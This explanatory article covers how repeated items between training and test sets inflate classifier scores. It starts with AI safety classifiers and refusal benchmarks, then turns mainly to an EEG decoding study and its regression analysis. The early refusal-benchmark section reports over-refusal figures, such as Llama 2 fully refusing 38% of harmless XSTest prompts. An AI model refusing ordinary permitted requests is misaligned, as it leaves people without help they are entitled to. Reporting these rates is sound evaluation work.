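# Repeated test items in safety-classifier evaluation, and whether the resulting overestimate grows with accuracy

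## What repeated test items are and how they raise a score

A repeated test item is an example that appears in both the training data and the test data of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as harmful or harmless. If the classifier memorized the right answer during training, it can return that answer at test time without having learned anything that would help with a new input. The score then overstates how well the classifier will do in use.

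This error can occur wherever people fit models to examples. It matters in AI safety because test scores are a large part of the case for using classifiers to screen chatbot traffic, and because developers often build sets of harmful and harmless prompts by rewording, translating and recombining a smaller number of prompts.

### Training data, test data and scores

Researchers who build a classifier divide their labelled examples into a training set, on which they fit the model, and a test set, which they keep aside until the model is finished. Accuracy is the share of test items that the model labels correctly. *Cross-validation*, a chapter of the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses an extreme case to show why the division is needed. A model that merely repeated the labels of its training examples would score perfectly on them and predict nothing useful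 about anything else. Many projects also keep a validation set, on which they compare settings or decide when to stop training. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development, which excludes validation sets.

When examples are scarce, researchers often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each fold. They then report the average score. The ordinary version does not keep related examples together, so when folds are assigned at random, copies of the same prompt can end up in both the training and test data. With ten folds, two copies of a prompt land in different folds about nine times in ten, and each copy is then used to test a model trained on the other. Repeating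 the procedure with a new shuffle does not help because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, the scores may agree closely from run to run and still measure the wrong thing.

Papers in this literature also often report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most classifiers give each item a score and call the item harmful if the score passes a threshold, so accuracy depends on the threshold chosen. AUC needs no threshold because it is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

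F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. It is low if either is low. F1 depends on the make-up of the test set, even without repeats. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, used a test set in which 97% of the items had the label "crime". A classifier that flagged every input as crime, and flagged no other category, would have reached an F1 of 0.910 on that test set, pooled over five categories.

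### Safety classifiers and refusal benchmarks

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless, or as an attack or not. For example, it should label the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" as harmless.

A guard model is a released safety classifier that screens another model's inputs and outputs. It is usually a fine-tuned language model, meaning a general text model trained further on a narrower task. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. The resulting model receives a written safety policy along with the conversation and returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. Its training data pairs the harmless prompt "How to make a cake" with a request for a bomb so that the model does not treat "make" as a sign of danger. Some guard models return several judgements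 at once. *TRACE* (2026) describes WildGuard as judging whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the arrays of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. If a user asks a chat model "Which train goes to the airport?", the probe should classify the resulting activations as "harmless". According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and researchers later adapted it for safety monitoring. Probes are appealing because they reuse work that the language model has already done, so they need little extra computation. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) had 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2%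 the size of the model they monitored, and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks.

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that measures how often the chat model itself declines harmful requests or wrongly declines harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Meta's chat model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts when run with its original built-in instructions.

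Over-refusal and harmful compliance need separate figures. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model declines a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe content in reply to a toxic one. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 11.12% and a harmful compliance rate of 0.30%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had 0.26% and 29.71%. A repeated item can therefore make either rate misleadingly low, depending on whether training taught the model to answer that prompt or to decline it.

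### Four routes from the test set into training

The simplest case is an exact repeat, where the same text appears in both the training and test data. This can happen through ordinary bookkeeping. Górski and colleagues had added the test and adversarial portions of a public benchmark to their pool as normal training sources. When they audited the pool, they found 899 of the benchmark's 900 test items in it and dropped the benchmark from their evaluation. The same check found no exact overlap with another test set, which had 520 prompts. Such checks take little computation, because a computer can reduce each item to a short code (a hash) and look for matching codes.

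Near-duplicates are harder to find. They make the same request and differ only in wording or small details, such as "How long should I boil an egg?" and "How many minutes does an egg need to boil?" Common ways of building safety data produce many of them. The Qwen Team collected seed prompts for each category of harm, had language models write further examples from the seeds, and translated its data into 15 additional languages. A random split of such data would often put a prompt in one set and its translation in the other, though the two share hardly any words. *MiST* (2026), which concerns language models for cybersecurity, acknowledges that its filters catch exact and lightly modified copies but cannot rule out paraphrases.

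Two prompts can have similar wording without being near-duplicates. For most of their harmless prompts, Röttger and colleagues wrote a harmful counterpart with as few edits as possible, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. The prompts in each pair make different requests and have opposite labels. If a pair were split between training and test, a classifier that had memorised the training prompt and matched the test prompt to it by wording would mislabel the test prompt, so such pairs would tend to lower that classifier's score.

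A test item can also be new but come from a source or template that fed the training set. Suppose every harmful prompt in a pool comes from one collection, written as blunt commands, and every harmless prompt comes from a forum where people ask polite questions. A classifier could do well by telling commands from questions. It would be using source identity (which dataset or template an example comes from), whereas repeats and near-duplicates reveal item identity (which particular prompt it is). *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a collection of time-series datasets, makes this distinction for recordings. When one subject or device supplies data to both sides of a split, a model can do well by recognising the source instead of the class. Templates can create the same problem in text. Górski and colleagues generated 200 of their training prompts by combining lists of verbs, targets,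 actions and contexts, so prompts with different content share a frame. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy of leakage, which *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) summarises, likewise lists duplicates and non-independent samples as separate types.

The remaining route is contamination, the presence of benchmark items in the training data of a released model. Public benchmarks are on the web, and developers train language models on web text. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants of the items may remain. But finding an item in the training data does not prove that it raised a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites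 earlier work that distinguishes memorisation (storing examples) from exploitation (using stored examples to score higher).

The usual remedy is a grouped split, which puts all versions of an item in either the training set or the test set. In scikit-learn's GroupKFold, the user gives each example a group label, and no group appears in both sets. The choice of label determines which overlap the split removes. Researchers can group by item or by source, as in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which keeps a whole dataset out of training and tests on it.

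| Route into training | Split grouped by item | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | Removes them | Misses prompts that two datasets share |
| Near-duplicates | Removes those that the grouping method finds | Misses versions that sit in another dataset |
| Same source or template | Leaves it in place | Removes it, unless datasets share a source or template |
| Benchmark items in a released model's training data | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |

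Grouping can make a large difference. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, 75% of test images would have a near-duplicate in training under a random split, and none do under the grouped one. The grouped figure is zero by construction and depends on how a group is defined. Two images count as near-duplicates if each differs from a central image in at most 6 bits of a 64-bit code that summarises its appearance, so a pair just outside that limit can still end up on opposite sides of the split. Groups of prompts are harder to define, because whether two prompts make the same request is a judgement about meaning.

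Splitting the data differently cannot undo contamination, because the model was trained on the test items before the researcher made the split. This applies to guard models and probes as well as to chat models. A developer may group the fine-tuning data carefully and still start from a language model whose earlier training included the test prompts.

### Apparent accuracy, clean accuracy and inflation

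Apparent accuracy is the score on a test set that may include repeats of training items. Clean accuracy is the score on test items that do not repeat training items. Inflation is apparent accuracy minus clean accuracy, in percentage points. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measures the effect of leakage in tabular data the same way, but with AUC instead of accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, 20 of which have a copy in the training set. The classifier labels all 20 of those correctly, and 64 of the other 80. Its apparent accuracy is 84%. Its clean accuracy, which counts only the prompts without a copy, is 64 out of 80, or 80%. The repeated items therefore inflate the score by 4 points.

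The general rule is

inflation = *r* × (*m* − *c*),

where *r* is the share of test items with a repeat, *m* is the accuracy on those items and *c* is the clean accuracy. Here that gives 0.2 × (100 − 80) = 4. So even when a fifth of the test is compromised and the classifier has memorised all of it, the score moves by only a few points, since the classifier would have labelled most of those prompts correctly anyway.

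The subtraction assumes that the 20 repeated prompts are about as hard as the other 80. If they are easier, part of the 4-point difference does not come from memorization. The estimate is also noisy, because with 80 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the clean score is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the inflation. Researchers can instead remove the copies from the training set, retrain, and score the new model on the same 100 prompts. This keeps the test constant but gives the model less training data, which may lower its score for reasons unrelated to memorization.

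The inflation slope is the change in inflation for each extra point of apparent accuracy. It measures whether inflation grows with the reported score, which it need not do even when scores are inflated. Two variations on the example show this. Suppose a better classifier also gets all 20 repeated prompts right, and 76 of the other 80. Its apparent accuracy is 96%, its clean accuracy is 95%, and its inflation is 1 point. Its apparent accuracy is 12 points higher than the first classifier's and its inflation is 3 points lower, so the slope is −0.25. Now suppose several classifiers all get 64 of the 80 clean prompts right and differ only in how much they memorised, so that they label 16, 18 or 20 of the repeated prompts correctly. Their apparent accuracies are 80%, 82% and 84%, their inflations are 0, 2 and 4 points, and the slope is +1.

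Repeated items inflate scores in both patterns. The slope of inflation against accuracy is negative when classifiers differ in skill and all memorise fully, and positive when they differ only in how much they memorise. Real collections of classifiers differ in both, so the sign has to be measured. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) gives the score ceiling as one reason leaks affect some datasets more than others: a clean AUC of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01. Safety classifiers now often score close to that ceiling. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports many models above 95% F1 on several public benchmarks. Inflation at that level must be small, but a single point may decide which model ranks first.

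One classifier with both an apparent and a clean score is enough to detect inflation, but estimating how inflation changes with accuracy takes many such classifiers, over a wide enough range of accuracy to show a trend. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, had these data for models that decode brain recordings, and they report the overestimate and its growth with accuracy as separate findings.

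## Brain-recording experiments that trained and tested on the same pictures

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the small voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. In a typical decoding experiment, a person looks at a picture for half a second while electrodes record, and a classifier, called a decoder, assigns the recording to a class such as "human face" or "fruit". The recordings are noisy, so researchers often show each picture many times. Kilgallen and colleagues measured how training and testing a decoder on responses to the same pictures affects its score. They call the error the repeated-stimulus confound, because the identity of the picture affects both what the decoder learns and how well it scores.

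### The Stanford dataset

Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues (2015), in *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, recorded brain activity from ten people as they looked at 72 photographs, 12 in each of six classes: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, fruit and vegetables, and inanimate objects. Each photograph appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for 750 milliseconds. Each person saw every photograph 72 times over two sessions about a week apart, which gave 5,184 responses per person. After cleaning, each response consisted of 32 voltage readings from each of 124 electrodes, or 3,968 numbers.

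Kaneshiro and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of object produce similar brain responses, and they used a decoder's mistakes to measure similarity. They shuffled each person's responses and divided them into ten folds. For each picture, the training set held about 65 responses and the test set held about seven others. The decoder used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with straight boundaries. It chose the right class 40.68% of the time, where guessing would give 16.67%.

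Later researchers turned the dataset into a benchmark and competed on accuracy, so it began to matter whether scores would be as high on new photographs.

### How a decoder can learn pictures instead of classes

Two photographs of fruit differ in colour, outline and contrast, and the brain's response depends partly on such details. Kilgallen and colleagues liken a recording to a noisy copy of the picture. Noisy copies of one photograph resemble each other more than they resemble copies of another, so responses to one picture tend to form a cluster. With only 12 pictures in a class, a decoder can score well by learning 12 clusters and giving them all the same label, without learning anything the pictures have in common.

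The simplest example is the k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN), which stores all the training responses and gives a new response the most common label among the closest stored ones. If a new response to a picture of a banana is closest to earlier responses to the same picture, kNN correctly labels it "fruit or vegetable", even if responses to bananas and grapes have nothing in common. A neural network can similarly learn the label of each picture rather than what the pictures in a category share, although it doesn't store a list of its training examples. Each picture supplies dozens of similar examples with the same label, and they all push the network's parameters in much the same direction.

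Kaneshiro and colleagues had already found evidence that individual pictures produce distinguishable brain recordings. They trained a decoder to identify the exact photograph, and it succeeded 14.46% of the time, against a chance level of 1.39%. Knowing the class would not account for this, because a decoder that always got the class right and then guessed among its 12 pictures would average only 8.33%. In a separate test with just the 12 inanimate objects, the decoder picked the right one 28.87% of the time, compared with 8.33% for guessing.

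### One trained decoder, two tests

An earlier version of the work, *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024), ran two separate cross-validations. In the first, every picture appeared in both the training and test data. In the second, decoders were trained on 11 pictures from each class and tested on the twelfth. Both used 4,752 training responses per person in each fold, but they produced different decoders, trained on 72 pictures in the first and 66 in the second. A lower score on unseen pictures could therefore partly reflect less varied training data. Neural networks also start from random parameters, so two training runs can differ for that reason alone.

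The 2025 experiment avoids the problem by giving both tests to the same trained decoder. For each person, the procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the 5,184 responses into 12 groups by picture. Each group holds all 72 responses to one picture from each class, 432 responses in total.
2. Divide the same responses into 12 groups a second time, now putting six responses to every picture in each group. This again makes 432.
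3. Take one group from each division. The two groups share 36 responses, six for each of six pictures. Set these aside.
4. Use the 396 responses left in the picture group as the unseen-picture test, and the 396 left in the mixed group as the familiar-picture test.
5. Train the decoder on everything outside the two groups, which is 66 responses to each of 66 pictures, and score it on both tests.
6. Repeat with the next pair of groups until every picture has been in the unseen-picture test once.

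The familiar-picture test gives the apparent accuracy, and the unseen-picture test gives the clean accuracy. Neither test uses responses from the training data. The only systematic difference is whether the decoder was trained on other responses to the same picture.

Within a single fold, the two tests still use different pictures, six in the unseen-picture test and 66 in the familiar-picture test. If the six happen to be hard to classify, the gap in that fold will be too large. This evens out over the 12 folds because each picture contributes 66 responses to each type of test.

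The way Kilgallen and colleagues selected each decoder's settings probably favours memorisation. They used further cross-validation inside the training set, so neither test influenced the selection. But the inner folds contained responses to every training picture, which rewards settings that do well on familiar pictures. Selecting settings on held-out pictures might have raised the decoders' scores on unseen pictures somewhat and narrowed the gap.

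### Accuracy on familiar and unseen pictures

Kilgallen and colleagues tested 14 decoders. Eight came from papers that had used the Stanford data, and six were general methods that EEG researchers often use. All 14 scored higher on familiar pictures.

| Decoder | Kind | Familiar pictures (%) | Unseen pictures (%) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From papers that used the dataset* | | | | |
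| LDA | Linear | 39.82 | 35.36 | 4.46 |
| ADCNN | Convolutional network | 51.26 | 43.32 | 7.94 |
| AW1DCNN | Convolutional network | 48.99 | 42.34 | 6.65 |
| EEGCT-Slim | Convolutional transformer | 50.24 | 42.82 | 7.42 |
| EEGCT-Wide | Convolutional transformer | 45.59 | 39.76 | 5.82 |
| RLSTM | Recurrent network | 46.48 | 40.43 | 6.04 |
| STST | Transformer | 45.19 | 40.02 | 5.17 |
| TSCNN | Graph network | 45.42 | 39.84 | 5.58 |
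| *General methods* | | | | |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 43.84 | 38.12 | 5.72 |
| kNN | Nearest neighbours | 25.51 | 24.07 | 1.44 |
| SVC | Support vector machine | 41.97 | 36.56 | 5.42 |
| ShallowConvNet | Convolutional network | 37.73 | 34.74 | 2.99 |
| DeepConvNet | Convolutional network | 43.47 | 38.89 | 4.58 |
| EEGNet | Convolutional network | 49.17 | 42.85 | 6.32 |

The figures are averages over the ten people, and some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The attention-driven convolutional network ADCNN had the largest inflation, at 7.94 points, which made its apparent accuracy about 18% higher than its clean accuracy. kNN had the smallest, at 1.44 points, and performed poorly on both tests. Models with higher apparent accuracy mostly had larger inflation, a pattern that Kilgallen and colleagues examined in a separate regression.

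The abstract gives the overestimate for the published decoders as 4.46 to 7.42 points, but that range leaves out ADCNN. With ADCNN included, the overestimates for the eight published decoders range from 4.46 to 7.94 points.

To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, Kilgallen and colleagues averaged each person's results over the 12 folds and tested whether the mean gap across the ten people was above zero. It was above zero for every decoder (p < 0.001, after correction for 14 tests). The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. For ADCNN, the confidence interval runs from 3.88 to 12.00 points. Because all ten people looked at the same 72 photographs, the intervals describe how the result might vary with other people but not with other pictures.

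The decoders did learn something about the classes. Even kNN reached 24.07% on unseen pictures, well above the 16.67% expected from guessing. The later decoders also kept a good part of their improvement over the original study. On unseen pictures, the seven of them scored 39.76% to 43.32%, which is 4.4 to 8.0 points above LDA's 35.36%. Kilgallen and colleagues write that the advances appear to vanish once the confound is gone. This is roughly true if the later decoders' scores are compared with the 40.68% that Kaneshiro and colleagues published, but that score was measured on familiar pictures.

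### Made-up categories

The gap between the two tests is what one would expect if decoders memorise pictures. To check this explanation directly, Kilgallen and colleagues gave the photographs new labels that meant nothing. They formed 12 groups of six, each containing one picture from every real class. One group might hold a particular hand, a particular face and a particular carrot, and the next group a different hand, face and vegetable. Nothing sets the groups apart. For a picture outside the training data, a decoder should therefore be right one time in 12, or 8.33%. (Kilgallen and colleagues print 8.25%, a slip too small to affect the results.)

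On familiar pictures, ADCNN assigned 19.50% of responses to the correct made-up group, compared with 8.49% on unseen pictures. The other decoders scored 9.92% to 16.58% on familiar pictures and 8.17% to 8.79% on unseen ones. Of the 14 decoders, all but DeepConvNet (9.92%) scored significantly above chance on familiar pictures, and none did on unseen ones.

Since the labels have no meaning, a decoder can beat chance only by recognising responses to particular pictures and returning the labels that went with them in training. The control therefore shows that decoders can learn individual pictures from group labels alone. The chance-level scores on unseen pictures also make other explanations unlikely, such as a general fault in the recordings or the code, which would probably have raised scores on both seen and unseen pictures.

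The control does not measure how much a decoder relies on memorised pictures when the classes are real, because the decoder can then also use features that the pictures in a class share. Inflation was higher with made-up groups than with real classes for ADCNN (11.01 points against 7.94), but lower for DeepConvNet (1.72 against 4.58).

In 2024, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind ran a similar test on the Stanford data in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, using only familiar pictures. DeepConvNet scored 16.65%, the highest of six decoders, and LDA scored 14.25%, compared with 10.90% in the later experiment. The amount of memorisation can therefore change with the training procedure, even for the same method and recordings.

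Kilgallen and colleagues use the made-up groups to argue that the flawed method could support almost any claim. Suppose a researcher showed people photographs of faces and trained a decoder to predict the star sign of the person in each photograph. If the same faces appeared in training and test data, the decoder would probably beat chance, and the researcher could report evidence of extrasensory perception.

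### How many papers had the problem

Kilgallen and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used the Stanford data to decode object classes, including the original. They concluded that 18 had trained and tested on responses to the same pictures. The remaining paper did not describe its evaluation well enough to judge, but it compared its accuracy with a score from one of the 18. The review's abstract gives the number of affected publications as 16, while the text gives 18. In their 2024 abstract, they had counted 13 out of 19, but from a somewhat different list of papers.

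Most of the affected papers used ten-fold cross-validation. Two tested on a single response to each picture, which left as many as possible for training. Two others, by the same authors, noted that repetition could bias a decoder and used only 12 showings of each picture. They also checked their results on other datasets, so the problem probably affects them less.

The audit establishes how the papers split their data, but it does not measure how much each paper's accuracy was inflated. Only seven of the 19 papers gave enough detail for Kilgallen and colleagues to try to replicate them. The papers also relied on their accuracy figures to different degrees. Kaneshiro and colleagues used decoding as a step towards comparing classes, whereas most of the later papers presented a higher score as their main evidence that a new method worked.

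### When the time of recording gives the class away

An earlier dispute in EEG research concerned a different error, which can occur even if nobody sees a picture twice. In a block design, the experimenter shows all the pictures of one class in a row. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. A decoder can therefore infer the class from the time of recording. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) says that the signal "encodes a clock". Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, examined a dataset with 40 classes in which each person saw the 50 pictures of a class within 25 seconds. The dataset's own code scored 93.7%. Accuracy fell to about 3%, near the chance level of 2.5%, when they tested on a person whose recordings were not in training, although differences between people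 could also lower that score. They then made new recordings with the classes in random order. Decoders stayed at chance on the true labels but were close to perfect when each picture was labelled by the block in which it had appeared. In reply, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accepted that slow drift had inflated their original result of about 83%. They reported about 50% after filtering it out, and blamed most of the effect in the new recordings on long sessions without breaks. They had already kept all responses to a picture on one side of the split, which does not prevent this error. The Stanford experiment largely avoids it, because pictures from all six classes appeared in random order. Block designs remain in use, and *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation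 Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which a decoder mostly confused neighbouring letters of the alphabet, as it would if it relied on recording time.

### Replication problems and tuning on the test set

Kilgallen and colleagues had to reconstruct several of the eight published decoders. Source code was available for only two, STST and TSCNN, and in both cases it lacked the steps that prepare the recordings. The published description of RLSTM was inconsistent, so they had to change the design to make it run. The description of ADCNN, the decoder with the largest inflation, was ambiguous about one component.

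Three decoders scored well below their published accuracy on familiar pictures when replicated. RLSTM was 6.2 percentage points lower, TSCNN 8.9 and STST 9.6. Kilgallen and colleagues describe these differences as 11% to 18%, which are percentages of the published scores. They describe the remaining published decoders as within 4.5% of the original results, but EEGCT-Wide was 6.7 points lower, with a published accuracy of 52.33% and a replicated accuracy of 45.59%.

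These shortfalls do not undermine the comparison between familiar and unseen pictures, since each replicated decoder was tested on both, but they make it harder to estimate how much too high a particular published score was. The original decoder may have been better than the reconstruction, or its score may have contained errors that the replication removed.

One likely error of that kind is tuning on the test set. If researchers try many settings and report the one with the best test score, they partly select for luck. Kilgallen and colleagues found this practice in all but two of the papers whose decoders they replicated. One of the two did not explain how its settings were chosen. The other, the original study, used the whole dataset, including the test responses, to find a compact representation of the recordings before splitting them.

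Repeated pictures can worsen the bias from tuning on the test set. A setting that encourages memorisation raises the score on familiar pictures, so researchers who choose settings by that score will tend to pick it. Kilgallen and colleagues used neither of their tests to choose settings, so their inflation figures exclude this extra bias. The published scores may include it, but the experiment cannot measure how much of the 6 to 10 missing points it explains.

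### Evidence from other recordings

The paired test has been run on one dataset only, with an unusually small set of pictures and many repetitions of each.

Kilgallen and colleagues name three other widely used EEG datasets that also contain repeated pictures, but they did not measure inflation in them. In one of these datasets, people saw each of 200 test pictures 80 times. For their 2024 conference paper, Kilgallen and colleagues sorted 115 of those pictures into five meaningless groups of 23. All six decoders beat the 20% chance level, scoring from 22.1% to 30.6%. Memorisation therefore also occurs with nearly four times as many pictures per group as in the Stanford version. They did not test the decoders on unseen pictures, though, and the dataset comes with separate training and test pictures, so a researcher would have to re-split it to make the same mistake.

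Heinrich's master's thesis, *EEG Visual Object Decoding Under Controlled Protocols* (2026), provides independent evidence from a new dataset built to separate the effects of different experimental choices. Heinrich found that repetition, block design, session organisation and the cleaning of recordings can each measurably change decoding results.

Related problems occur in listening experiments, where a decoder works out which of several speakers a person is attending to. In *CoupleFlow*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) point out that in most such datasets every listener hears the same stories, and that in some the stories are replayed. Holding out a recording session therefore does not keep its speech out of the training data. The datasets had no reliable record of which speech each trial contained, so Alavi and Williamson matched trials by the loudness patterns of their audio and kept matching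 trials in the same fold.

According to Alavi and Williamson, some decoders that scored 95% to 97% from one second of EEG fall to near chance when the training and test data come from different trials. That drop is far larger than any in the Stanford experiment, but it has several possible causes. The decoders could recognise the trial itself or use eye movements towards the speaker. Timing may also contribute. In *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks scored significantly lower on recordings made without a block design, while a linear method did not. None of these listening results isolates the effect of repeated speech the way the paired test does for repeated pictures.

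## Does the overestimate grow with accuracy? The EEG regression and its arithmetic

In the Stanford experiment, decoders that scored higher on familiar pictures mostly had larger inflation. Kilgallen and colleagues estimated that each extra point of apparent accuracy goes with about 0.26 points more inflation. If that held generally, the highest scores in a field would be the least reliable, and progress from one method to the next would be smaller than it looks. But the estimate needs care because inflation is apparent accuracy minus clean accuracy, so the regression compares apparent accuracy with a quantity that contains it.

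### The fitted line

After averaging over the 12 folds, Kilgallen and colleagues had an apparent score and a clean score for each of 14 decoders on each of ten people, which makes 140 pairs. They fitted the equation

inflation = β₀ + β₁ × apparent accuracy + decoder offset + person offset + error.

This is a linear mixed-effects model, which fits one straight line to all the pairs but shifts it up or down by a constant amount for each decoder and each person. The offsets matter because the 14 results from one person are not independent, since some people's recordings may produce more inflation than others whatever the method.

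The slope β₁ was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30) and the intercept β₀ was −6.19 (−7.83 to −4.55). The offsets had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between people and 0.5 points between decoders. The intercept describes a decoder that is never right, so it has no practical meaning. The line reaches zero inflation at an apparent accuracy of about 24%, just below the score of kNN, the weakest decoder.

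Kilgallen and colleagues applied the line to STST, a decoder with a published accuracy of 54.82%. The predicted inflation is −6.19 + 0.26 × 54.82 = 8.06 points, which leaves a clean accuracy of about 46.76%. The line is less precise than these decimals suggest, because any slope between 0.255 and 0.265 rounds to 0.26, and that range alone moves the predicted inflation from 7.8 to 8.3 points. The prediction is also an extrapolation, since the highest decoder average in the experiment was 51.26%. The reconstructed STST reached only 45.19% on familiar pictures. If the original gained the other 9.6 points by tuning on the test set, none of them would carry over to new pictures, but the line implies that about three quarters of them would.

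Subtracting inflation from apparent accuracy gives the line for clean accuracy:

clean accuracy = 6.19 + 0.74 × apparent accuracy (ignoring the offsets and the error).

Two decoders that are one point apart on familiar pictures are therefore about 0.74 points apart on unseen ones. Kilgallen and colleagues give this figure as 0.76, which appears to be a slip, because they also write that the confound exaggerates improvements by a factor of about 1.35, which matches 1/0.74, not 1/0.76 (1.32). *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* derives the same identity for patients' scores, where the slope of recovery on initial impairment and the slope of the final score on the initial score always add up to 1.

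A slope of this size shrinks the differences between decoders but hardly changes their order. On both tests, ADCNN ranks first and kNN, ShallowConvNet and LDA take the last three places. The changes in between are small. EEGNet, for example, moves from third to second by 0.03 points.

Part of the slope is also unsurprising. A decoder that performs at chance on familiar pictures has not benefited from memorisation, so inflation should start near zero and rise from there. Across the 14 decoders, inflation made up between 14% and 23% of the accuracy above chance, and about 20% on average. If it had been exactly 20% for every decoder, the slope would have been 0.20. Most of the 0.26 therefore reflects a roughly constant proportion, and the rest reflects higher-scoring decoders owing a larger share of their success to repetition. A slope of zero would mean a constant gap between the two scores,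 while proportional scores would produce a positive slope. Kilgallen and colleagues mistakenly write that a slope of zero would make the scores proportional.

### The earlier estimate of 0.66

At a conference in August 2024, Kilgallen and colleagues had reported that clean accuracy rose by only 0.66 points for each point of apparent accuracy above chance. Their regression predicted clean accuracy from apparent accuracy after subtracting the chance level from both. The subtraction doesn't change the slope, so 0.66 can be compared with the 2025 slope of 0.74. The overestimate therefore grew by 0.34 points per point of apparent accuracy in the 2024 analysis and by 0.26 points in the 2025 analysis.

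The 2024 experiment trained its six decoders separately for the two tests, so a lucky training run raised only one score. That weakens the correlation between the two scores and lowers the estimated gain. The later estimate is more reliable because each trained decoder was scored on both tests, though the different selection of decoders may also account for some of the change between the estimates.

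Kilgallen and colleagues also warned in 2024 that the decoder TSCNN's published accuracy of 54.28% might be about 12.73 points too high. They seem to have calculated this by multiplying the regression's slope, 0.34, by the 37.6 points by which TSCNN exceeded chance, leaving out the intercept, which they did not report. The 2025 regression line includes an intercept and gives an overestimate of 7.9 points for the same accuracy.

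### How a slope can appear when nothing grows

In another 2024 paper, Kilgallen and colleagues called it "intuitive" that inflation would rise with the reported score. The regression is consistent with this, but a regression of this kind can produce a positive slope even when inflation is the same for every decoder.

Write A for apparent accuracy and C for clean accuracy. The variance of A, Var(A), measures how widely the apparent scores spread. The covariance, Cov(A, C), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. In a simple regression of inflation on apparent accuracy,

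slope = Cov(A − C, A) / Var(A) = 1 − Cov(A, C) / Var(A).

Anything that changes apparent scores without changing clean scores adds to Var(A) but not to Cov(A, C), which makes the slope more positive. Suppose the decoders' true accuracies have a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6 points), every decoder's score is inflated by exactly 5 points, and random error adds a variance of 4 to the apparent scores. Then Var(A) is 40, Cov(A, C) is 36, and the slope is 1 − 36/40 = 0.10. Decoders that were lucky on the familiar-picture test look both more accurate and more inflated, although the true inflation is 5 points for all of them.

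Researchers in medicine and biology meet this problem when they ask whether a change depends on the starting value. They call the overlap between the two quantities "mathematical coupling" and the effect of random error "regression to the mean". Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive the slope expected when the true change is unrelated to the true starting value. Its size equals the share of the variance in the starting measurements that comes from error. They recommend comparing the observed slope with that value instead of zero.

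One of Fontanari and Santos's examples concerns telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, in 111 blue tits. Birds that started with longer telomeres seemed to lose more length, with a slope of 0.77. But only about 48% of the variance in a single measurement came from real differences between birds, so error alone would give a slope of 0.52. The 95% interval for the observed slope, 0.517 to 1.037, just included 0.52. They concluded that the apparent relationship could be regression to the mean.

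Kilgallen and colleagues compared their slope with zero, so their significance test does not rule out this explanation, but their scores probably contain too little random error for it to be right. Random error alone would have to make up about 26% of the variance in apparent accuracy to produce a slope of 0.26. Each person's apparent score for a decoder rests on 4,752 test responses. If the responses are independent, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the error variance about 0.5, compared with a variance of about 43 among the 14 decoders' average scores. Luck in training adds little to the relevant error because it affects both tests. The offsets in the mixed model absorb some of the real variation, which increases the proportion due to error, but they are unlikely to raise it to a quarter.

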